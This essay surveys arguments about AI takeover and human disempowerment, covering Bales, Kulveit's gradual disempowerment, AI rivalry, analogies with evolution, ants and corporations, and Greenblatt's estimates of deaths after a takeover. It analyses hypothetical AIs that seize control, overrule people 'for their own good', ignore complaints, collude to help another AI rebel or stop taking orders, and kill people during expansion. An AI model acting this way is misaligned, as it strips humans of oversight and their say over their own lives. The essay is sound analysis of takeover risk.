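An agent that acquires enormous power might not use it against anyone. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and so can do more things, while her patients gain years of healthy life. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so we need a further reason to think that people would lose out.

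According to the philosopher Bales, an agent might want power over people so that it could use their labour or stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only within a limited range of ability, which he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak agent can't control people, while an extremely strong one can do the work better itself and has little to fear from them. If AI improves steadily, it will presumably pass through this zone, but any AI able to control humanity might already have no need to.

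Force may be a poor choice for an AI. Countries often trade for what they want from one another because war is expensive and the attacker might lose. An AI that attacked people would likewise have to expect them to fight back, with help from any AIs they still controlled.

An agent with no interest in people's labour could still want their land and energy. How much it took would depend on the scope of its goals. A system that only has to say within the next minute whether to buy a share needs few resources, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AIs will have such open-ended goals. If they do, and if they are as capable as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine, he finds the case for human disempowerment relatively strong, but he considers the arguments for both assumptions speculative.

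People could lose their say over the future without suffering in their daily lives. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AIs control the rest of the galaxy. He calls this *disenfranchisement*, as distinct from losing the means to live a good life. Step 3 requires only disenfranchisement, which an agent could cause even if it neither hated people nor found them useful.

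### Overruling people for their own good

Unlike an indifferent agent, one that cares about people has a motive to overrule their decisions for their own good. If it is sure it knows better than they do, it may want to stop them from smoking, starting wars or marrying the wrong person.

An agent might score outcomes by adding people's welfare to 0.4 times their influence over decisions. If humans stay in control, welfare is 6 and influence is 10, for a score of 10. If the agent takes charge, welfare is 9 and influence is 0, for a score of 9. The agent therefore leaves humans in control. Its developers then double the weight on welfare, hoping to make the agent kinder. Human control now scores 16 and the agent's rule scores 18. The agent takes charge because it now cares more about people's welfare, while the weight on their influence hasn't changed.

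In this form of partial alignment, the shared desire itself causes the harm. This answers part of Thorstad's question, because the agent only has to underweight one thing that humans care about, their say in their own lives. It doesn't need to value anything odd more than it values humanity. Training could also turn a reasonable rule into a motive of this kind. Carlsmith mentions an AI that is trained to be harmless and ends up wanting to minimise harm even in the distant future. Since people will go on harming each other for as long as they are free to, such an AI would have a lasting reason to restrict their freedom.

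Overruling people is sometimes clearly acceptable, as when doctors treat unconscious patients or parents stop toddlers from running into the road. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this and the coach uses the power to develop their skills, so it would be silly to say that the coach disempowers them. An AI that told people when to exercise might not disempower them either.

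But the players can presumably leave the team, and a sincerely benevolent AI with total control might not let anyone leave. Philosophers disagree about whether such an AI would dominate people. On one view that Bales discusses, power over others is acceptable if its holder uses it for their benefit, as a sincere AI would. On another, power is illegitimate if its holder *could* use it against people's interests, even if the holder never does. People would be disenfranchised on either view, because the AI would decide every important question by its own opinion of what is good for them.

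Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on how accurate the agent's idea of human welfare is. If the idea were accurate and included the value of making one's own choices, the agent would probably override people rarely and mildly. If it were slightly wrong, nobody would have the power to correct it, and the agent would blame people's complaints on the same poor judgement that had persuaded it to take charge. An agent unsure of its own judgement would have some reason to listen. No experiment shows how often powerful agents would override people in this way, so the argument rests mainly on how overconfident people with too much power tend to behave.

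### Handing decisions over

Humans could also lose their part in decisions without any agent wanting them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could push people out of the economy, culture and government through many small, sensible choices.

They give two reasons why these institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't work without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, so those that ruin their followers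 tend to die out.

AI could make firms and governments less dependent on people for the first time. A firm that checks every AI decision with a human manager will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may have to give up the checks or go out of business. Expectations can speed up the change. If young people think AI will soon do a job better, fewer will train for it, and employers will then have to use AI because they can't find qualified people. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies will have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

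Kulveit and colleagues think that attempts to stop the process in one area would meet pressure from the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that benefit from automation could spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Rising wages would also be little reassurance, because in a simplified model that the researchers adapt from economists' work, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

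The early stages might even look like a golden age. The illustrative figures below assume that humans begin with 95 percent of the world's wealth and that their wealth grows by 2 percent a year, while wealth controlled by AIs grows by 10 percent.

| Years from now | Human wealth, compared with today | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 95% |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 30% |
| 100 | 7.2 times | 1% |

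In this scenario, people are seven times richer after a century but have almost no influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and consider even this an enormous loss of human potential. In *absolute disempowerment*, which is worse, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

Humans could lose their part in decisions even if no single AI lacks a crucial human desire. Every AI could do exactly what its owner asked, and the owners, each trying to keep up with the others, could still produce a world that none of them wanted. So making individual AIs obedient would not be enough to prevent this. The incomplete goal belongs to the system as a whole, in which markets reward whoever meets paying demand. Workers have benefited from markets partly because they were useful and had money to spend.

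The main weakness of the story is that people seem to watch it happen without resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who expected to lose their livelihoods would organise, and some would fight. Their beliefs could change events even if those beliefs were mistaken, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people still decide whether to go through it.

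Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and they answer that each institution puts pressure on the rest. Jedlička is right that this doesn't make the outcome inevitable. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he expects the struggle to be dangerous. He thinks the most serious upheavals might come before the AI exists, from people reacting to what they expect it to be. His criticism is a reason to think that humans are less likely to slide smoothly into irrelevance, but not that a good future is much more likely.

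It is also uncertain how much people's influence depends on their being useful. Pensioners in many democracies keep their votes and incomes although nobody needs their labour, which is some evidence that laws and habits can protect people who have stopped working. But there has never been a society in which almost nobody's work was needed. Pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children and most of whom hope to retire.

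### Rivalry among many agents

If many AIs with different goals exist at once, perhaps none will be strong enough to rule alone. People could then side with some AIs against others, as Bales suggests, and any AI planning to seize power would have to account for its rivals as well as humans.

Rivalry among AIs also reduces what each can gain from a takeover. If ten AIs have to cooperate and divide the world equally, an agent that values every unit of resources the same gets a tenth of what it would have had alone. It should join only if $p/10 > H$, where $p$ is the chance that the takeover succeeds and $H$ is the fraction of what it wants that it gets under human control. Since $p$ is at most 1, it will never join if $H$ is 20 percent. An agent that is easy to satisfy loses less by sharing, but it also has less reason to rebel.

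One commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay argues that AIs would usually do better by trading than by fighting. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could sell its services and buy a vast number of them. If a war broke out, the commenter expects humans and AIs to be on both sides. The commenter also points out that most people already live among others who don't share their values and could overpower them, yet violent takeovers are uncommon. This is a fair reply to the claim that different values are enough to cause a war. It is less reassuring about AIs that are far more capable than people, because peace among humans depends partly on their being roughly equal and useful to one another.

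Having AIs guard against each other also works only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three AIs watch over a fourth, and each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to help it rebel. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are willing is one in a thousand. If all three have the same flaw because the same company trained them in the same way, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Carlsmith notes that copies of a single model are especially likely to share faults. Even without cooperating, the AIs could leave people with no reliable AI to call on if each stopped taking orders for its own reasons.

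A balance of power among AIs doesn't guarantee humans a place in it. Small countries have sometimes kept their independence by being useful to one great power or troublesome to another. To do the same, people would need something to offer, such as labour, legal ownership or control of the electricity supply, and they might have less of it each year. Many AIs could also use up what people need even if each took only a little, which Bales compares to a plague of locusts.

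Competition also drives the gradual handover. The commenter who expects AIs to trade concedes that the argument doesn't cover a peaceful transfer of control, in which people give up their authority voluntarily. A world with many rival AI companies might be safer from a coup than a world with one, but each company would face more pressure to remove slow human managers. Governments could relieve that pressure by requiring every firm to keep people in charge of certain decisions. The rule would have to apply in every competing country, and the governments enforcing it would also be tempted to speed up their own decisions by letting AI make them.

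## Comparisons with natural selection, humans and corporations

Nobody has yet seen an AI that can get almost exactly what it wants, so people on both sides of the argument look for evidence in other optimisers. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection, which also produced agents whose desires only partly match what they were selected for.

### Natural selection and human desires

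Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but people want hot meals for their own sake. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that natural selection could instead have given people one overriding desire for descendants. People would then have wanted hot meals and sharp axes only as a way to have more descendants. Another page of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gives the example of a squirrel, which hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts and plausibly doesn't know that this will give it food later.

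For a long time, such desires were good proxies for reproduction. People who liked sweet things ate ripe fruit and got energy, and people who liked sex had children. Then people invented calorie-free sweeteners and reliable contraception. Their desires stayed the same, but they could now satisfy them without getting energy or having children, and often did.

In this comparison, humans stand for the AI and natural selection stands for its developers. As human technology improved, natural selection lost some of its influence over how many children people have. It still has some, because people who badly want children tend to have more of them, and if that desire is partly hereditary, it will spread. But this takes many generations, and technology changes much faster.

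Humans are doing very well by the standard of natural selection, though, which is how many copies of their genes exist. There are about eight billion people, far more than before the contraceptive pill. Jacob Cannell, a critic of the comparison, has argued that if human desires only partly match that standard and still led to so many copies of human genes, an AI whose desires partly match ours might bring about a lot of what people want.

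Defenders of the comparison can reply that people could have far more children than they do. If every couple raised eight, the population would quadruple each generation, yet most couples who could afford eight have far fewer. People might also leave their genes behind altogether if they could one day live as software, as some hope to. The number of gene copies would then fall to zero even though everyone got what they wanted. Nobody knows whether that will happen. So far, humans are an example of a moderately capable agent whose desires partly match what selection favors, and the result has been good as measured by gene copies. The objection therefore counts against the claim that contraception has already been a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about far more capable agents.

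The comparison with natural selection also fails because natural selection has no foresight. It couldn't adjust people's desires in time when they started using contraception. Developers can test a model before they release it and retrain it if they dislike what they find. In this respect, they are more like a dog breeder who keeps only the gentle puppies. But a model could be more intelligent than its developers, a problem dog breeders have never faced with their dogs.

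### Is training like evolution?

Critics also doubt that natural selection resembles *gradient descent*, the method that trains neural networks. Gradient descent measures a network's error on a batch of examples and works out how the error would change if each adjustable number in the network were slightly different. It then moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

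Here $\theta_i$ is one of the numbers, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* defends the comparison between gradient descent and evolution. Under a handful of assumptions, he writes, the two do the same thing in the limit, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. If slightly longer necks bring slightly more offspring, for example, necks get longer on average. Calculating the gradient directly is a far more efficient way to find the same change. Buckman concedes that the comparison is awkward in some ways, since large language models already have more parameters than human DNA has letters and can do much more at the start of a session than a newborn baby can.

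Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* and Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* both argue against the comparison with natural selection. 80,000 Hours lists them in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, its page of references on the book. AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.

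A common objection appears in the forum post *natural selection vs gradient descent*. Natural selection shaped the brain's structure and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which developers choose along with the network's structure. This suggests that gradient descent is more like the learning in a growing child's brain than like natural selection.

If training resembles upbringing, there is more reason for hope, because upbringing often succeeds in instilling values. Most children who grow up among people who keep their promises learn to keep promises too. But a child already wants affection and hates being left alone, which gives parents something to build on. The network that developers start with has no such feelings.

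In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against loose biological analogies. They think natural selection and gradient descent are alike in that both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour fits, but they expect the differences to make AI less friendly than humans.

The main reason given for why humans evolved real friendship is the size of the genome. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total, which left no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. The simplest way for genes to build a person who looked like a good friend was to build one who was. Gradient descent can adjust billions or trillions of numbers with each batch of text and store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without friendship. Even evolution seldom arrived at the human solution.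 Lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

However, this difference could also help developers. A method that can store so much detail can store far more about what people want than natural selection put into a genome, though a model may contain this information without sharing those desires.

Human evolution is good evidence that optimising for one thing can produce an agent that wants other things. But we can't infer much from it about how often this happens, because it is a single case and differs from AI training in ways that could make the result of AI training better or worse.

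### Wade's flour beetles

An experiment with insects shows how selection can satisfy a measure in ways few people would have chosen. Some biologists once believed that animals evolve to limit their own breeding so that their group doesn't run out of food. Others replied that within any group, animals that held back would leave fewer offspring than the rest, so restraint could spread only if whole groups died out or multiplied at rates too extreme to occur in nature.

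Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, created such conditions artificially. He kept separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and selected among them every 37 days by their number of adults. In one treatment he bred the next round mainly from the smallest populations, and in another mainly from the largest. He did not select among the control populations, so he could use them to measure the effect of competition between individual beetles alone.

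The selected populations responded within three or four generations, while the controls shrank from more than 200 adults to around 50. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Nine rounds take 333 days, so this ninefold difference arose in less than a year.

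In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that adult beetles in the small populations evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain their breeding. Eating its neighbours' young leaves more room for a beetle's own young and keeps the population small, which is what the experimenter measured. Laying fewer eggs also helps to keep the population small, but the beetle then leaves fewer offspring.

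This account slightly oversimplifies the results. Some of the small populations were more cannibalistic than the controls, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, and laying fewer eggs is close to the restraint that some biologists had expected. The experiment also did not show that selection between groups fails. A reader's reply titled *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* objects that the populations did become small, whether or not through cannibalism. ProSocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection* adds that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the later laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had an effect in every one.

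Wade's experiment matters to the argument about partly shared desires because he selected for few adults and got few adults, using a measure that did not include restraint. People expected restraint because it seemed to them the natural way to keep a population small.

Selection can also produce what people want if they can measure it directly. Goldsby and colleagues worked with 400 groups of computer programs that copied themselves and competed for space. A program could run faster by doing one of five logical tasks, and the hardest task increased its speed the most. The researchers, however, copied the groups whose members did the widest variety of tasks. With selection on both individuals and groups, the groups averaged 4.5 of the five tasks, compared with 0.8 when only individuals competed. Even when every task slowed down the program that did it, the groups averaged 3.7. The researchers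 could count the variety they wanted, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how good a future is.

Wade's experiment shows how selection can exploit what a measure leaves out, but not what happens once an optimiser is too powerful to stop. The beetles never became more capable while it ran. Although young beetles died, Wade kept control and could have ended the experiment on any day.

### Humans and other species

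Humans have far more power than any other animal, yet many people like nature and want to preserve it. Some people hope that an AI would keep humans around for a similar reason. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider how the human wish to preserve nature works in practice. They set aside cases in which people put another goal first, because better technology might remove the conflict.

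Even then, they argue, people's other tastes affect which parts of nature they protect. Pandas have many defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little attention. People might even wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria on purpose.

They also discuss botflies and screwworm flies, whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. With good enough technology, people who love nature might keep these flies but alter them to numb their hosts or lay their eggs in plants. Similarly, an AI that liked humans might create a new breed of humans without loneliness, or without music.

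The example is persuasive because the people who would alter the flies mean well, but they would do it largely for the sake of the flies' victims. An AI with the same motive might start by making humans less cruel. Some humans would welcome that, and the rest would need a way to refuse. Disagreement among humans offers some protection, because conservationists who oppose altering wild species at all can slow down those who want to do it, but an AI with complete control would not have to persuade anyone.

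Horses show what can happen to animals that people no longer need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. He thinks the number of cows might also collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat. Human affection saved horses as a species, but it didn't give them control over their lives. People decide where most of them live and which may breed.

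In a comment on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that most human societies would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment. He put a trillionth at about $100 a year for all of humanity. Soares answered that people who preserved the environment might still change it deeply, and that an AI that treated humans this way would end up with a facsimile of humanity. Christiano's point is a good reason to think that a powerful agent might spare something it cares about only slightly, but a weaker reason to think that the agent would leave it unchanged.

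AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for helping people. Humans also didn't learn their values from other animals, so an AI might come to care about humans in a way that humans don't care about other species.

### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer puts humans in the AI's position. A superintelligent AI might be as far ahead of humans as humans are ahead of ants, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He assumes that the humans really do what the ants want, as ants understand it, and describes the results in seven fictional memoirs, each with a different version of the arrangement.

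| What the humans do or may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and a disease destroys many colonies |
| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help ants only in the usual ways | They identify a deadly fungus but don't stop it |
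| Inform the ants, but never act for them | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Act on what they know, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, which must stay on Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light |

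The anteater farm example is the closest to the argument about partly shared desires. Humans and ants both want anteaters dead, but the humans don't mind if there are more anteaters to begin with. Once the humans can run anteater farms, they can get far more of the dead anteaters they want while making the ants worse off. The ants can't object because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

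Conitzer's main point is that even an agent that shared every desire ants have could fail them, because ants have no concept of an antifungal or a planet and so no wishes about either. In the last memoir, the council tries hard to follow the ants' preferences, but the ants have none about space travel. If the council maximised their pleasure minus their pain, he notes, it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for ants, so the ants would lose their say even though the council was trying to give them one.

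Conitzer admits that the analogy with ants is imperfect in several ways. For example, ants and humans both evolved, whereas people would build an AI. The most important difference is probably that people can keep learning new ideas, while an ant can never learn what a planet is. With enough help, people might therefore always be able to follow an AI's reasoning. Conitzer sees no reason to be confident of this, and points out that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development.

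He also concedes that some of these arrangements might not be so bad. Protecting the ants on an unchanged Earth would waste most of the universe's potential, but people who mainly want to go on living safely as they do now might accept a similar arrangement for themselves.

### Humans and other humans

If small differences in values are so dangerous, people with enough power should also be dangerous to one another. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks how good the future would be if an ordinary person became superintelligent, resolved the conflicts in their values, and rearranged the galaxies to suit themselves. The "atheism" of the title is a refusal to trust anyone else with that much power.

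Some of his friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated for ever, or with a machine that fed people pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of ruined futures, so from his point of view these friends are in effect paperclip maximisers, unless they would change their minds after reflection.

People who disagree about moral theory usually agree about everyday cases, such as whether to steal from the poor. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track for a while and then go to opposite ends of the map. Following one theory to its extreme might mean filling the universe with drugged rats, while following another might mean having everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even utilitarians could end up far apart, because some want as much happiness as possible, while others want only to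 prevent suffering and would be satisfied with an empty universe.

Yudkowsky's and Soares's reasons for expecting AIs to go astray also seem to apply to people. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, which is as true of humans as of machines. Soares expects the first AIs to be messy collections of drives whose final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts, but human minds are messy too. Many human desires are also selfish, so Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, however similar their brains are.

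The natural reply is that humans are much more like one another than like an AI. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say people share an enormous number of values without noticing. Carlsmith accepts that humans are more alike, but he says nobody has shown they are alike enough. Humans might reach similar values after reflection, but in this essay he calls that a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

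If people took this reasoning to its conclusion, they would not trust anyone else with the future, or even their own future selves, whose values might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximiser, and that the argument's assumptions can be questioned in many ways.

If small differences in values were always ruinous, an AI that perfectly obeyed one person would give everyone else a nearly worthless future. It seems more likely that people could tolerate many of their differences even then, which is a serious problem for the claim that *any* small difference is ruinous. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that an AI's values would differ from human values by more than humans' values differ from each other, or in a worse way. The fragility of value is not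 enough to show this, so they have to rely on their prediction that training produces strange preferences.

Carlsmith suggests thinking of the problem partly as one of power. People have never all had the same values, and they live together partly because courts, rivals and other constraints stop any one person from getting everything they want. As a result, nobody has to find out what another person would do with control of a galaxy. No human has come close to having that much power, since even Stalin depended on soldiers and officials.

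However, Carlsmith imagines a world of competing staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers, which could be more varied than a world with a single ruler and still have no humans in it. He thinks that goodness needs enough power behind it to be protected, but not power over everything.

A commenter on his essay is more optimistic. Every newborn has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, but the commenter doubts that people would be better off, even selfishly, if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Similarly, in a world with 80 billion human-level agents, 90 percent of them AIs, people might not be better off without the AIs. The commenter admits that this world could go badly if the AIs were warlike, stayed outside human culture or united against humans. This comparison, like others with peaceful human neighbours, is weaker for AIs far more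 capable than people.

### Corporations

A company that pursues profit is a familiar example of an optimiser. Its goal partly overlaps with what people want, because customers usually pay only for things they want. But a factory that makes good, cheap shoes may also pour dye into a river without giving the people who fish downstream any say.

Laws can bring the company's goal closer to what people want by making harm expensive. Suppose that treating the waste costs $C$, the fine for dumping it is $F$, and the chance of getting caught is $p$. A company that cares only about profit will treat the waste if

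$$pF > C$$

If treatment costs $2 million and dumping carries a 30 percent chance of a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $3 million, so the company treats its waste. If it then learns to hide the dye and halves its chance of getting caught, the expected fine falls to $1.5 million and it goes back to dumping. Its behavior changes because it has become more capable, even though its goal and the law are the same.

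Greater capability can also help a company influence the law or sell people things they later regret buying. Tobacco companies gave smokers something they wanted and made many of them ill.

Yet companies have also done people much good, and they have not excluded humans from all important decisions. One reason is that people run them. Employees sometimes refuse to do things they think are wrong, and managers want things besides profit, such as a quiet life. A company also needs workers and returning customers, and a court can fine it or break it up.

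Companies show that people can live with powerful optimisers that share only some human desires, at least while the optimisers depend on people. A company run entirely by AI would have no employees who could refuse an order. If it sold mainly to other companies of the same kind, it would also have little reason to care what human customers wanted. This is one way gradual disempowerment could happen. Courts could still restrain such a company, as long as people ran the courts.

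## Whether a little care for humans would be enough

Some people who accept much of the argument about partly shared desires think that if a very powerful AI cared about humans even slightly, this could be enough to keep them alive and even comfortable. The AI might have this slight care even if it mostly wanted things that people find worthless. Many companies give a small part of their profits to charity, and a charity can do a lot of good with a sum that is small for a large company. A very powerful AI would be richer than any company.

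Christiano made this case in comments on two of Soares's essays. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them as a side effect of using the resources they live on. Christiano replied that the AI would gain so little from this that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more. He saw the main question as whether an AI would have such a preference, and he thought Soares had given no good reason to be confident that it wouldn't care.

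In comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Paul Christiano calls an agent kind if it spends some of its resources, even a trivial amount, on helping weaker agents that already exist get what they want. Humans are kind in this sense, since many of them care at least a little about what cows want and don't merely like having cows around. Humans are also the only example we have of a mind this capable, so he finds it strange to be nearly certain that AIs will lack even a millionth as much kindness.

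### How little it would cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. He asks how much energy it would lose by leaving a gap for the light that now reaches Earth. If $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, the fraction is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

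The Sun gives out about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, so a billionth of its output is about $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ watts, roughly twice what the Earth receives. Divided among eight billion people, that comes to about 48 million watts each, while a human body runs on about 100 watts.

| Share of the Sun's output | Watts | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ | About twice the sunlight that reaches Earth |
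| One trillionth | $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ | The energy needs of nearly 500 times as many human bodies as exist, but only about 1/450 of Earth's sunlight |
| Two millionths of a billionth | $8 \times 10^{11}$ | The energy needs of everyone's body |

Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He compares asking it to spare us some sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't pay for something he had no interest in. Christiano doesn't really disagree, because his hope also depends on the AI caring about humans.

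If an AI intended to spread through the universe, sparing people might hold it back mainly by delaying it, since some distant galaxies move out of reach while it waits. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. The option that takes the fewest resources might be to scan people's brains and run them as software, which he guesses could take about a trillionth, though many people would regard that as death.

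### A budget or a preference

Caring a billionth as much about people as about everything else does not necessarily mean spending a billionth of one's resources on them. Suppose an agent gives people a fraction $x$ of its resources, keeps the rest for its own projects, and gives people's interests a weight $w$. Two agents with the same $w$ might have these utility functions:

$$U_1 = (1-w)(1-x) + wx \qquad U_2 = (1-w)\ln(1-x) + w\ln x$$

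If $w$ is a billionth, the first agent does best by giving people nothing, because every unit of resources is worth more to it elsewhere. The second agent gives people exactly a billionth of its resources, because its other projects bring diminishing returns and the first few units it spends on people are extremely valuable to it.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that an AI that cares a little about humans might still give them nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples one percent of the time. A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI could care enough about people to give up one star for them but not a hundred billion.

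Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of care that comes with a budget, and that he would call the other kind a slight preference. He also thinks agents can care about more than how matter ends up arranged. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Another commenter finds it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to scale, and thinks this insensitivity would damage its general abilities. That seems too strong, because an agent can be excellent at planning whatever the shape of its utility function. But the objection does show that "a little care" can mean different things, only some of which would save anyone.

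### How many people might die

Greenblatt's estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would then die, on average, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

| Cause | Greenblatt's guess about deaths | Chance of extinction |
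|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or do something equivalent | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

To reach the first row, he starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least some small motive to keep people alive. That motive might not be enough, because an AI could be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, be racing other AIs, or never get round to something it cared about so little. He puts the chance of such a failure at about 15 percent, after allowing for AIs that care much more than slightly. This gives people about a 72 percent chance (0.85 × 0.85) of surviving the expansion, which he raises a little because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

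Slight care for humans would help much less with the other two rows. An AI fighting for control might kill people because that was the surest way to win, even if it preferred not to. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. In such a conflict, going a few days faster could decide which AI won, even though it would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group.

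Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and he has revised his estimates. In an earlier comment he gave a 50 percent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about 20 percent. After publishing the notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35 percent. The figures are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. They make it hard to justify near-certainty that everyone would die, though they do not establish that extinction is unlikely.

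### Care for the right thing

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. First, they doubt that an AI would start to care about something just because its training data mentioned it. They suspect that the tendency to pick up odd concerns from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and a tribal past.

They then suppose that an AI did acquire a preference for "free people getting what they want", as one of millions or billions of preferences, and devoted a billionth of the universe to it. They still expect its other preferences to distort this one, because all the AI's preferences together determine how it uses that share, while the small weight determines only the share's size. Soares told Christiano that he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but that he wouldn't choose this if the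 same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship.

A distorted form of care for humans can also leave no people at all. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that a plush toy can satisfy a child's wish for a pet, and wonders whether a simple imitation of humans might satisfy an AI.

Even without distortion, the phrase "free people getting what they want" has many readings, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that few of them lead to a good future. In one of their examples, the AI grants anyone's wishes, within a small budget of energy and matter. Humanity ends the first time someone wishes for its destruction. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of making that wish in a given year, humanity would have only about a 0.03 percent chance of surviving the year. This AI cares about each wish but not about the other people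 the wish affects.

The AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s cares about what people wanted when its training began, but not about what their descendants come to want. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that someone had frozen culture and morality thousands of years ago. People alive today might be comfortable with a freeze in the 2020s, since it would preserve their own values. Later generations would lose the most, because they could see that a rule was cruel but be unable to change it.

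An AI that edits humans to suit its own tastes might remove their aggression, and then their tendency to object to the edits. It values a kind of creature and treats existing humans as material for making it. It isn't attached to the particular people who exist, and it doesn't believe they should have to agree to the changes.

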